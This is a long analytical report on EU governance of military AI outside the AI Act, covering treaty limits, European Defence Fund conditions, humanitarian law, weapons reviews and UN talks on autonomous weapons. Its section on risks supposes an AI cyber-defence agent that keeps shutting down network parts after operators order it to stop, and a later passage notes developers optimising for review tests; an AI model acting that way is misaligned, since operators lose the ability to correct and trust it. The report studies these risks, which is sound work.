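# Governance of military AI in the European Union outside the AI Act

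## What the AI Act leaves out and who governs military AI instead

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use, or that others run on their behalf. It ranges from software that predicts when a truck engine will fail to weapons that find and attack targets. No single law governs it in the European Union. The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act of 2024, does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Other rules, which vary widely in age and strength, apply instead: the EU's founding treaties, the law of armed conflict, conditions on EU defence grants, resolutions of the European Parliament, policies that governments write for their own forces, and principles and guidance from NATO and the European Defence Agency.

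The EU also helps to pay for such systems, mainly through the European Defence Fund (EDF), a 2021–2027 programme for joint defence research and development. According to *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026), an overview by the law firm CMS, the fund's 2024 call produced 62 projects with an EU contribution of close to €1 billion, and in April 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced another 57 projects worth €1.07 billion. Much of this money goes to other areas, such as missile defence, but some goes to AI, including a swarm of ten small uncrewed aircraft.

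### What the Act excludes, and why

The AI Act mainly regulates products on the EU market. It bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, requires transparency from some others and leaves the rest unregulated.

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes areas outside the scope of EU law and leaves the member states' powers over national security intact. The exclusion that matters most for armed forces covers AI systems in so far as anyone, whether a ministry or a private contractor, sells, supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Act also does not apply to systems that nobody has put on the EU market or into service there, if people in the EU use only the output and only for those same purposes. For example, it would not cover software running in the United States that supplies target analysis to a European army.

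The European Union gave its reasons for these exclusions in Recital 24 of the AI Act, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that a recital has no binding force by itself, though courts and authorities use it to interpret the articles. For national security, Recital 24 cites the special operational needs of security work and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the responsibility of each member state alone. For defence, it cites the same article and adds that defence policy is subject to public international law, which it calls the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. This added argument is only as strong as the international rules it relies on, whereas the argument from national responsibility doesn't depend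 on them.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that whether the exclusion applies depends on a system's purpose, not who operates it. If an army lends its image-analysis software to the police, or to a civil protection service looking for flood victims, the Act covers that use, even if it is temporary.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 regulation that simplifies parts of the Act, rewrote two other paragraphs of Article 2 and added a new one, but left the military exclusion in paragraph 3 unchanged.

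Some lawyers doubt that the whole exclusion is valid. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou cites a 2020 judgment, *La Quadrature du Net*, in which the EU's Court of Justice confined the national security exception to purely governmental activity. EU law applies once a state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law regulates. The exclusion in Article 2(3) also covers private companies, so on this reading it arguably conflicts with higher-ranking law. No court has yet had to decide the question. The judgment concerned communications data, and it is unclear how much the argument would change for a missile. The argument is stronger for intelligence software that uses personal data from private firms. Vogiatzoglou argues that EU data protection law and fundamental rights apply to such software whatever the AI Act excludes.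 According to CMS, export controls and procurement law also still apply.

### Three kinds of military AI

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. EU texts usually call it a "lethal autonomous weapon". According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, the weapon's sensors take in information about the surroundings, and the weapon strikes when that information fits a generalised "target profile", such as the shape and heat of a tank. The person who launched the weapon does not choose the particular tank, and may not know which one it will hit, or exactly when and where. According to Asia Times, one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on impact, can already select their own targets.

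A decision-support system analyses data or recommends targets or actions, but leaves the formal decision to a person. IntSen2, an EDF project, uses AI to support the analysis of images from European satellites. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI warns that people rely too heavily on the output of such systems, which can be unreliable. An officer who has ten minutes to approve forty recommended targets makes the formal decision but can exercise little judgement over each one.

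General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, can do many tasks and be built into many products. Military headquarters staff have begun to use them. The French armed forces ministry has a partnership with the company Mistral AI, and *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026) reports that its uses include drafting arms contracts and planning naval missions. Drafting contracts is office work, but planning missions is close to decision support. The partnership also covers a robotic unit called Pendragon. The term "general-purpose" therefore gives little indication of how dangerous a particular use is. A product's civilian origin does not bring the army's use of it under the AI Act, because Recital 24 excludes civilian systems that armed forces use for military purposes. The Act does, however, place separate duties on companies that market general-purpose models in the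 EU.

### Three risks

The first risk is autonomy in targeting, where a machine instead of a person selects who or what to attack. The concern is partly legal, because the law holds people responsible for the use of force and for judging whether a target is military and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. It is also technical. The ICRC notes that AI systems are especially prone to fail when an opponent is trying to deceive them, as opponents in war are doing most of the time.

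Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, including one that nobody intended. Suppose a decision-support system wrongly classifies a neighbour's exercise as preparation for an attack. Relying on that assessment, a commander puts missile crews on alert. The neighbour's own software flags the alert, and the neighbour puts its crews on alert too. This can happen even when people make every decision and no machine chooses a target. Speed makes such escalation more likely because it leaves less time to discover the mistake. A faster pace of war is among the ICRC's main concerns about military AI.

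Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can involve systems that aren't weapons. Another EDF project, AIDA, develops software agents that respond to cyberattacks, partly without waiting for a human. If such an agent kept shutting down parts of a military network after its operators told it to stop, they would have lost control of it.

A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles is the opposite case. It selects its own targets, but the crew can switch it off, and its use against a missile already in flight is unlikely to widen a war. One failure can lead to another. For example, a weapon that its operators cannot recall may hit something that starts a larger conflict. Even so, a safeguard against one risk may do nothing about another. A rule that a person must approve every strike addresses autonomy in targeting, but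 it would not have stopped either of the two commanders in the example above.

### In the loop and on the loop

Debates about human control often distinguish between a person "in the loop", who must approve an attack before the system can carry it out, and a person "on the loop", who watches the system and can stop it but does not need to approve the attack. For example, if an air-defence battery detects an approaching object and its operator does nothing, the battery holds its fire if the operator is in the loop and shoots if the operator is on the loop. A weapon with an operator on the loop is autonomous under the definition above because it needs no further human action, even though somebody is supervising it.

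Neither phrase describes how much the operator understands or how many seconds they have to decide. Officials and diplomats therefore often use a more demanding test, meaningful human control, which requires humans to keep real influence over selecting and attacking targets. An operator who approves whatever the screen proposes is in the loop but may not have meaningful human control. The test appears in EU funding law and in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

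### What force the rules have

A treaty binds the states that have joined it. The Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocol I, which contain much of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), are treaties. So are the EU's founding treaties, which also define the EU's powers. An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly to companies and authorities in every member state, and national courts must apply it even if no national law implements it.

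Defence is mostly handled separately, under the common foreign and security policy (CFSP). Member states' governments make CFSP decisions, mostly by unanimity, and do not pass legislation. Their decisions bind the member states, but the Court of Justice has only narrow powers in this field, so pressure to comply comes more from other member states than from the courts.

As CMS explains, the European Defence Fund (EDF) does not pay for weapons that lack meaningful human control over target selection and the decision to engage when they strike individuals. This condition is legally binding on applicants for EDF money, but it does not apply to a defence ministry that develops the same weapon from its own budget.

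The remaining kinds of rule have little or no legal force of their own. A European Parliament resolution on military AI records what a majority of its members want, but it does not bind the Commission or national governments. A national doctrine is a government's written policy for its own forces. Soldiers must obey the orders that put it into practice, so it may shape an army's daily conduct more than a treaty does, but the ministry that wrote it can also rewrite it. A political declaration, such as NATO's six Principles of Responsible Use for AI, is a public promise among governments. The difference between such a promise and a treaty matters a great deal to governments. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, left open in November whether future measures on autonomous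 weapons would be legally binding.

Technical guidance advises engineers, buyers and officials on how to do something properly, such as testing a system. The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act are legal guidance. The Commission calls them non-binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. Guidance can still become binding in practice, for example when a ministry writes a technical standard into a purchase contract and the supplier has to meet it. In *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify similarly says that defence systems already face procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory".

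### Four questions to ask of each rule

Such different instruments can be compared by asking whom each one binds, at what stage of a system's life it applies, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

For a civilian high-risk system, such as software that sifts job applications, the AI Act binds the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. The Act applies from sale or first use, and not to laboratory research before that. The provider must carry out a conformity assessment, in some cases with an outside body, and national market surveillance authorities can investigate afterwards. A breach can lead to a fine or to the withdrawal of the product.

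Different instruments govern military AI, and they leave gaps between them. Conditions on an EDF grant apply during research and development, a phase the AI Act largely leaves unregulated even for civilian products, but not once the system is in service. Besliu found no single EU institution with authority to track AI systems from EDF projects after the projects end, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the fund covers only research and development. Member states are responsible for the systems after that stage.

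When a military system moves into civilian use, the AI Act begins to apply. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that a check at that point comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected their data or what assumptions they built in. A provider could in principle keep such records from the start, but if the training data is classified, a civilian regulator probably would not get to see them.

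Consequences are often the hardest of the four to establish. CMS observes that if an AI system contributes to an unlawful strike, investigators have to trace responsibility through design, testing, procurement, deployment, supervision and use, and that this is harder when the system's behaviour changes over time. The engineer, the purchasing official and the officer who gave the order may each answer to a different authority under a different one of these rules.

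## What the EU treaties allow, and proposals for a common law on military AI

The EU can make law only where its member states have given it that power in the treaties. Its power is broad for civilian AI, where the AI Act rests mainly on the power to regulate the single market, but much narrower in defence. Several analysts still think the EU could adopt common rules on military AI, though they disagree about how.

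### The limits, article by article

The Treaty on European Union (TEU) sets up the EU's institutions and contains the chapter on foreign policy and defence. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) sets out the EU's detailed powers over the single market, industry, research and trade.

EU law still applies to armies in part, even though Article 4(2) TEU reserves national security to the member states. In 2021, in a case about a Slovenian soldier on guard duty, the Court of Justice held that the EU's limits on working time can cover routine service of that kind, but not military operations. By the same reasoning, the Union would have more room to regulate an army's payroll software than its targeting software.

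Article 24 TEU gives the Union a foreign and security policy that covers "all questions relating to the Union's security", which is wide enough to include military AI. But the same article excludes legislative acts, so the Union cannot use this power to pass a law like the AI Act. Decisions are made by the Council, where national ministers meet, and must usually be unanimous. The European Parliament, which has an equal say on most EU laws, can only ask questions, hold debates and make recommendations in this area.

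Article 31 allows majority votes on some foreign policy decisions and lets heads of government add others, but its fourth paragraph rules out both for decisions with military or defence implications. One government can therefore block a decision on military AI. A government that dislikes a decision but doesn't want to block it can abstain and formally declare that it will not apply the decision. The decision fails if the governments that do this represent at least a third of the member states and at least a third of the EU's population.

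Article 41(2) keeps the cost of military operations out of the EU budget. Member states pay for them, normally in proportion to the size of their economies. The Union therefore cannot attach conditions on how forces use AI to an operational budget, because it has none.

Under Article 42 the Union can send military missions abroad, but only with forces that member states lend it. A common defence would need a unanimous decision by the heads of government, which every state would then have to adopt under its own constitution. Until then, the Union's defence policy must respect the neutrality of some members and the NATO obligations of others. Articles 42 and 45 also task the European Defence Agency with identifying what equipment armies lack, proposing joint projects, supporting research and evaluating whether governments keep their promises on capabilities. The agency works under the Council's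 authority and cannot issue binding rules to armies or inspect their weapons.

Article 346 TFEU contains another exception (European Union, 2016). A member state may take the measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests connected with making or trading arms, and it may withhold information whose disclosure would harm those interests. A ministry can rely on this to buy a targeting system from a national supplier without an open tender. The exception applies to a list of arms that the Council drew up in 1958, before modern software, but officials read the list broadly.

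The Court of Justice reads the Article 346 exception narrowly. In a 2012 case about a turntable for electromagnetic measurements, which the Finnish forces had bought without a tender, it held that a product with largely similar civilian uses qualifies only if it was specially designed, or substantially modified, for military purposes, even if the buyer intends to use it militarily. A ministry would find it hard to invoke the exception for an off-the-shelf language model, but would have a better case for a model that a contractor had retrained on classified target data.

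Article 24 TEU excludes the common foreign and security policy from the Court of Justice's jurisdiction, with two exceptions. The Court can rule on the boundary between this policy and the Union's other powers, and it can review sanctions against people and companies. In a 2024 case about the EU's rule-of-law mission in Kosovo, it ruled that it can also hear claims about acts that have no direct link to political or strategic choices. A decision about which weapons European armies may use would almost certainly count as such a choice.

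### Money from industrial and research policy

The Union nevertheless spends billions on defence research, under powers outside the foreign policy chapter. *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which set up the EDF, rests on four articles of the TFEU. Article 173 allows support for the competitiveness of industry. Article 182 provides for research programmes, Article 183 for rules on who may take part, and Article 188 for the procedure by which the Parliament and the Council adopt those rules.

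This choice of powers allowed the Parliament and the Council to pass the regulation as an ordinary law, without unanimity. It also avoided the budget ban in Article 41(2), which covers only spending that arises from the foreign policy chapter.

The fund has to keep to an industrial purpose because Article 40 TEU forbids the Union to use either set of powers to encroach on the other. The Union therefore defined the fund's general objective as the competitiveness, efficiency and innovation capacity of the defence industry, and left "the production or use of weapons" out of the definition of a development project. A third of the €9.45 billion budget is for research and two thirds is for development.

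The same legal basis explains why the EU attaches conditions to funding but does not regulate use. Article 173(3) lets the Union support member states' measures for their industries, but excludes any harmonisation of national laws. The Union can fund a drone project on the condition that people keep control over the choice of targets, and a company that dislikes the condition can decline the money. The EDF's ban on funding certain autonomous weapons works this way. The Union cannot use Article 173 to require the 27 member states' armies to buy only drones that meet the condition.

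The Union has since used this technique more widely. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* amended five funding laws to encourage defence investment, and it relies on treaty articles about industry, research, regional development, infrastructure networks and the environment. In *To Close Its Military Tech Gap*, Banerjee proposes going further by creating a "European Defence Technology Union" through a regulation under Article 173(3). The proposal concerns cooperation between states, and the bar on harmonisation would apply to it too.

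### What a common law would contain

Before the final negotiations on the AI Act, the Brussels think tank CEPS proposed a common framework for both purely military AI and dual-use AI, which has civilian and military uses. The framework would use the AI Act's risk tiers and direct how companies and defence institutions develop, buy and use such systems. Without it, CEPS argues, member states will adopt different approaches and leave gaps in oversight, or let the defence industry manage the risks by itself.

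CEPS concedes that defence is not an EU competence, but notes that the Union has found ways around this in responding to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. CEPS does not name a treaty article that could serve as the framework's legal basis. The Union's workarounds since 2022 have mostly been funds, loans and industrial programmes, so they are a weak precedent for rules on how armies use AI.

Torregrosa Basco (2026) develops the same idea further in *Emerging Technologies and the Laws of War*, a report for Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders. The top tier could ban lethal autonomous weapons outright, and the rules would ideally cover a system's whole life, from research to use in the field. Torregrosa Basco accepts that a law of this scope would probably need a treaty change, which every member state would have to ratify. The fallback is a narrower law on research, development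 and market entry, which the Union arguably already has the power to pass, together with stricter conditions on EDF grants.

Neither proposal explains how to sort military systems into tiers. The AI Act ranks systems by the danger they pose to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Weapons are meant to endanger people, so the drafters would need a different criterion. They could, for example, rank systems by how likely they are to cause unlawful harm or escape their operators' control. Software that predicts engine failures would then rank low, and software that recommends targets would rank high. An autonomous weapon that seeks out and attacks people might fall under the ban, while a ship's gun that shoots down missiles probably would not.

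In an October 2025 policy brief, Kulueva favours revising the AI Act itself, partly because of what could happen before a war starts. If European governments rely on AI models with different training data and computing power, they may interpret the same cyberattack on one government differently, and respond differently. Common standards would make that less likely. A revision could delete the military exclusion from Article 2(3) of the Act, but it would not give the EU a power that the treaties withhold.

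### A law for the single market

The most promising legal basis is Article 114 TFEU, which allows the Union to harmonise national rules so that the single market works. The Parliament and the Council decide together. No single government has a veto, because the Council needs only a qualified majority of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the population.

Two directives from 2009 show that market law can apply to weapons. The defence procurement directive regulates how ministries put contracts for arms and sensitive equipment out to tender. The transfers directive regulates the licences that companies need to move defence products between member states. The European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) reports that the Commission is evaluating the transfers directive. The Commission has also proposed a package of changes to speed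 up defence projects, some of which are based on Article 114. All of these measures concern buying, selling and moving goods, or the conditions under which industry works, and none regulates how an army uses a weapon after delivery.

Article 114 allows the EU to regulate only where doing so improves the working of the internal market. In 2000 the Court of Justice struck down a broad EU ban on tobacco advertising because much of it did nothing to help trade. In 2019 it upheld stricter EU rules on civilian firearms, despite their public safety aims, because they also improved the working of the market. A law on military AI would have to pass the same test. Its drafters could argue that countries demand different test records for a targeting system, so suppliers have to do the work twice. That argument seems plausible for rules on testing, documentation and data quality, but it is much harder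 to argue that trade requires a rule on when a commander may switch a system on.

Santopinto (2024), in *The EU, Artificial Military Intelligence and Autonomous Lethal Weapons*, takes the stricter view that only the member states, acting unanimously, could launch an EU initiative on military AI. That is right for rules on use but seems too sweeping for rules on products, since the two directives of 2009 did not require unanimity.

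Even a well-drafted market law would leave some military AI uncovered. A government could invoke Article 346 for the most sensitive systems, which may also be the most dangerous. Software that a ministry writes for itself may never reach a market. The law would also need a majority in the Council, and there is little sign of one. Santopinto recounts that the Council insisted on excluding the military from the AI Act and that several governments, including France's, wanted to limit the Act's restrictions to protect Europe's strategic autonomy.

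### A binding decision by the governments

Under Article 29 TEU, the Council can define the Union's approach to a particular subject, and member states must then align their national policies with it. Such a decision can cover the use of weapons as well as their sale, and it can bind ministries, the bodies that matter most.

The closest precedent is the common position on arms exports, which the Council adopted in 2008. It sets eight criteria that governments must apply to every export licence application. For example, they must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the equipment for serious violations of international humanitarian law. A government that refuses a licence informs the other governments. If another government wants to approve essentially the same deal within three years, it must first consult the one that refused, and explain its decision if it goes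 ahead.

Member states still make the final decision on arms exports, and governments applying the same criteria reach different results. After the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, Germany stopped most arms exports to Saudi Arabia while France continued to supply it. The Council and the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs are responsible for compliance under Article 24, but neither can fine a member state.

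A similar decision on AI might oblige governments to keep meaningful human control over attacks, and to consult one another before they field a system that another member state has rejected as unsafe. All 27 governments would have to consent or abstain, and those that abstained could exempt themselves. The governments would also have to agree on what to regulate. When Santopinto wrote, neither the Council nor the Commission had adopted a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

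The Council could start more modestly, with the Union's own military missions, whose general conditions it already sets under Article 43 TEU. In January 2026 the European Parliament called for a framework on the "responsible use of technologies in defence" within the common security and defence policy, under which these missions operate. It did so in *Drones and new systems of warfare* (2026), a resolution adopted by 483 votes to 68, with 76 abstentions. The framework would cover harm to civilians, data protection and accountability, with advice from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. The European Commission's reply discusses industry, funding and infrastructure at length but does not address this request. Such a framework would be easier to agree on than rules for national armies, though EU missions are a small part of what those armies do.

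### An agreement among willing states

If member states cannot agree unanimously, the treaties offer two ways for a smaller group to go ahead within the Union. One is enhanced cooperation under Article 20 TEU, which lets at least nine member states adopt rules that bind only themselves, as a last resort. In foreign and security policy, however, the whole Council must authorise it unanimously, so a single opposed government can still block it.

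The second way is permanent structured cooperation, or PESCO, in which member states make binding commitments to one another on military capabilities. Creutz, Javadi and colleagues (2024) cite it in *The EU and Military AI Governance* as an example of how states overcome the Union's weak formal powers. Under Article 46, a qualified majority of the participants can suspend a state that no longer meets its commitments, an unusually firm sanction for this field. The commitments include spending, joint projects and the readiness of forces, and the participants could in principle add one on AI. This would require a unanimous vote, which is barely easier to get than agreement among all 27 member states, since only Malta does not take part.

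Willing governments could also sign a treaty outside EU law. Five countries did this in 1985 when they agreed at Schengen to remove border checks between them, and their arrangement became part of EU law years later. Such a treaty needs no EU competence, can cover the use of weapons and can admit countries from outside the Union. Creutz and colleagues favour building such coalitions with like-minded states. Csernatoni wants the EU to lead a broader initiative to set global standards (*Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, 2024), and repeats the call for European leadership after the use of AI in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran (*The Fog of AI War*, 2026).

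So far governments have mostly preferred voluntary commitments to treaties. All EU member states had joined a US-led political declaration on military AI by January 2024, according to the European Leadership Network's *What does global military AI governance need*. Support even for voluntary texts may be weakening. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that only 35 of 80 states signed the recommendations at a conference on responsible military AI in A Coruña in February 2026. Three years earlier, 57 states had endorsed the final statement at a similar summit in The Hague. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, proposes confidence-building measures as a way past the deadlock. These measures require less of governments than a treaty does.

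Of these routes, only a treaty among willing member states could govern the use of weapons without the consent of every member state. But it would not bind the governments least inclined to accept limits, whose systems most need them.

### Objections and replies

Of the objections to a common law, national sovereignty has the firmest basis in the treaties. Governments answer to their own voters for decisions about war, and many do not want the EU to help make them. Even the Parliament's drone resolution affirms national sovereignty in defence and calls on the member states, not the EU, to ensure meaningful human control over lethal force.

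Defenders of a common law can reply that governments already accept shared limits on their armies in the Geneva Conventions, and shared criteria for arms exports. A state that signs such an agreement uses its sovereignty rather than giving it up. This argument works better for a treaty among willing states than for a market law, which a majority could impose on a government that voted against it.

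A second worry is military disadvantage. If Russia or China fields faster and more autonomous weapons, European governments' restraint may put their own soldiers in greater danger. ECDPM's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* also questions whether international agreements have any effect in practice when the most powerful states openly sideline them. By contrast, Creutz and colleagues argue that Europe's best hope of influence is to set norms, because it trails the United States and China in investment and development.

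That diplomatic argument will not reassure a commander whose drones are losing. A better reply is that many of the proposed rules would put an army at little disadvantage in combat. Armies have their own reasons to want software that engineers have tested against deception and that operators can switch off. The objection is stronger against strict limits on autonomy. If an enemy jams the radio link to a drone that needs an operator's approval for each strike, the drone may be useless, while one that chooses its own target can still attack. The disagreement is over whether such cases are common enough, and the advantage large enough, to justify giving up control over who is attacked.

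Secrecy complicates any law modelled on the AI Act, which relies on technical documentation and on inspectors who can demand to see it. CEPS admits that requirements such as human oversight may often not be feasible for systems that run autonomously or in classified settings. Article 346 would let a government withhold its most sensitive files. However, national inspectors with security clearance could do the checks and share only their conclusions with other countries. The EDF already brings in independent experts to help assess the ethics of defence projects, and Article 39 TEU requires independent authorities to check how member states handle personal data when they carry out the common foreign and security policy. Outside scrutiny is therefore possible, although unlikely to be public.

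The last objection is that NATO, to which 23 of the 27 member states belong, already does this work. It has had an AI strategy since 2021, and it has a board to develop a certification standard for responsible AI. A second set of requirements could burden suppliers and make it harder for allied forces to operate together. CEPS replies that NATO's strategy may be difficult to put into practice and is no substitute for an EU-wide legal and ethical framework. Kulueva adds that some member states are outside the alliance.

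The EU could also avoid duplication by giving legal force to NATO standards. The European Parliament asked the Commission to do this for drones by proposing binding instruments to ensure that NATO standards are followed. It also wanted EU defence funding to depend on strict compliance with common standards for interoperability. The Commission offered only to look for ways to promote the use of standards through programmes such as the EDF.

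## International humanitarian law, weapons reviews and the United Nations talks

All 27 member states have joined the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and Additional Protocol I of 1977, which bind them to a common set of rules on how their armies may fight. The protocol covers wars between states, but much of it also binds them as customary law, including in civil wars. None of these treaties mentions artificial intelligence, but they apply to it because they regulate attacks and the people who carry them out, whatever technology those people use.

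### What the law requires of an attack

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Attackers may not target soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. An attacker who is unsure whether somebody is a civilian must assume that they are.

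A sensor may recognise a tank reliably, but the status of many other targets depends on facts that sensors cannot detect. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers before returning to civilian use. An autonomous weapon with that bus in its target profile could strike it after it has regained its protection. The ICRC therefore wants to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships. It would ban those that target people, because it can hardly envisage a realistic combat situation in which they would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks. If a front line has had no civilians near it for months, most of the danger to civilians is removed, but the weapon would still have to recognise a soldier who is trying to surrender.

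Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Software can help estimate the harm, for example by counting the people near a building or modelling a blast. Assessing the military advantage is much harder to automate. The value of destroying a bridge depends on whether the enemy's reserves are about to cross it, and there is no accepted formula for converting that value into civilian lives.

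With an autonomous weapon, a commander has to make this judgement before launch, and it must still be correct when the weapon strikes. That may be possible for a drone that searches an empty field for ten minutes, but if the drone searches a town for two days, nobody can foresee who will be near the target.

The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and to warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive. Autonomy makes this last duty difficult, because somebody has to notice the change and still be able to act on it. The problem is smaller with an artillery shell, which cannot be recalled either but usually lands within a minute or two of the decision to fire,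 leaving little time for the facts to change.

These rules also apply to people who use decision-support systems. An officer who approves a recommended target has a duty to verify it, which requires more than rereading the recommendation. If the officer could feasibly have checked a second source, the software's confidence score is a weak justification for not doing so.

### Who answers for a violation

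Article 91 of Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations. The state cannot pass this responsibility to a machine or a supplier. Lawyers disagree about whether a strike that results purely from a malfunction is a violation, because the law allows for honest and reasonable mistakes.

Individual criminal responsibility is narrower, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge. A commander commits a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm, but probably not by reasonably trusting software that misidentified a school as a barracks. Superiors are also liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent, but a weapon does not count as a subordinate. Some lawyers call the result a responsibility gap.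 Its size depends partly on how courts treat recklessness, which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted as sufficient for criminal responsibility for some unlawful attacks. On that approach, an officer who used a system despite knowing that it had failed its tests could be criminally liable.

States mostly investigate their own soldiers. Investigators would need records of what the AI system detected, what it recommended and what the operator saw. Without these records, they may be unable to tell a reckless decision from a reasonable one.

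### How a weapons review works

Article 36 of Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare is legal before they use it. The duty begins when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts it. "New" means new to that state, so an army that buys a drone already used elsewhere for ten years must still review it.

Article 36 plainly covers missiles, but software that only recommends targets is harder to classify because it destroys nothing itself. Such software may influence who is killed as much as a missile's guidance system does, yet a government that interprets "means or method of warfare" narrowly might never review it.

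The reviewers first check whether a treaty bans this type of weapon. The answer can differ between EU countries because Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. A device that explodes when it senses a person may therefore be illegal for Belgium but not for Finland.

The reviewers then apply the general prohibitions. They ask whether the weapon would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering, whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects, and whether it would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. Under Article 36, they must also determine whether using the weapon would be unlawful in only some circumstances. This matters most for AI, because few systems would be unlawful in all circumstances. For example, an autonomous anti-ship missile may be acceptable on the open ocean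 but not in a strait full of ferries.

Weapons reviewers need a technical description, test results, medical data on the injuries the weapon causes and an account of how the army plans to use it. For a system that relies on machine learning, they also need to know what data the developers trained it on, how often it confuses one object with another, and in what weather, light and terrain the testers measured these errors. The manufacturer holds much of this information and may treat it as a trade secret.

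The reviewers can approve the weapon, with or without conditions, reject it or ask for changes. Conditional approval is the most likely result for an autonomous weapon. The conditions might restrict it to attacking vehicles, operating in areas without civilians or searching for no more than half an hour. Such limits have no effect unless somebody writes them into the software, the manual or the commander's orders.

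Protocol I does not specify who conducts the review, and it does not require a state to publish the result or even to reveal that a review took place. No international body receives the files. Outsiders therefore have difficulty telling a government that reviews its weapons carefully in secret from one that does not review them.

Only a minority of EU states have publicly described a standing procedure for reviewing new weapons. Sweden has had one since 1974, and its reviewing body includes lawyers and military, medical and technical experts. Belgium created a commission in 2002, the Netherlands has an advisory committee, and Germany has a formal procedure within its defence ministry. France says that it reviews new weapons. There is little public evidence of reviews in many of the other states, though they may carry them out case by case.

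### When the software changes after the review

AI software may change within weeks of passing a review, whereas a rifle stays much the same for decades. To be 95% confident that a system wrongly attacks fewer than one in 1,000 of the protected objects it encounters, reviewers would need about 3,000 independent trials without an error, because a system with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 would pass that many trials only about 5% of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05).

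If engineers then retrain the system to recognise a new kind of camouflage, those 3,000 trials were of an older version. Their results may no longer hold, because retraining can make a model worse at things it used to do well. Even an unchanged system may behave differently in a new setting, so trials completed without failures in a Swedish summer are weak evidence that it will work in snow, and even weaker evidence that it will work in a city.

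The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, called for a new review whenever a modification significantly affected a weapon's expected effects or how it identifies, selects or engages targets. It also sought to stop weapons from significantly changing their own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning. This restriction would at least ensure that people had chosen to deploy the version in use.

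Full reviews of every update could be too slow for an army at war. One compromise is to run a fixed set of tests on each new version and refer it to lawyers only if its behaviour changes beyond an agreed limit. Developers may start to optimise for these tests, so the testers would need to keep some of them secret and replace them from time to time. Armies could also restrict use to conditions that resemble the tests, and treat a move to a new theatre of war as a reason for a new review. Lawyers can also join a project during design, when changes are cheaper.

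States have not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review. The expert group dropped the provision on modified systems from its final report in September 2026. Governments discussed the report days later at a preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). Ireland expressed disappointment at the omission, and France listed the subject among those that need more work. The United States said the experts had not had enough time to agree on when and how to review modifications. Article 36 still applies, but each government decides when an updated weapon becomes a new one.

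### The talks in Geneva

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties. Its five protocols each deal with one class of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so each has a veto. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and in 2023 they told the experts to formulate elements of "an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

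Much of the group's work followed a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden had promoted the idea with Norway in a 2022 paper. A Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, chaired the group from 2024 to 2026 and drafted the rolling text it worked on.

The December 2025 draft defined autonomous weapons in much the usual way, and specified that a system counted even if an operator had set the target parameters beforehand or it only damaged objects. Its first tier prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use. It also prohibited the use of any autonomous weapon when people could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires.

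For other autonomous weapons, states were to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and make sure that the weapon could be deactivated in time or would disable itself. This standard is more flexible than meaningful human control, for which EU members have a precedent in the conditions on European Defence Fund money.

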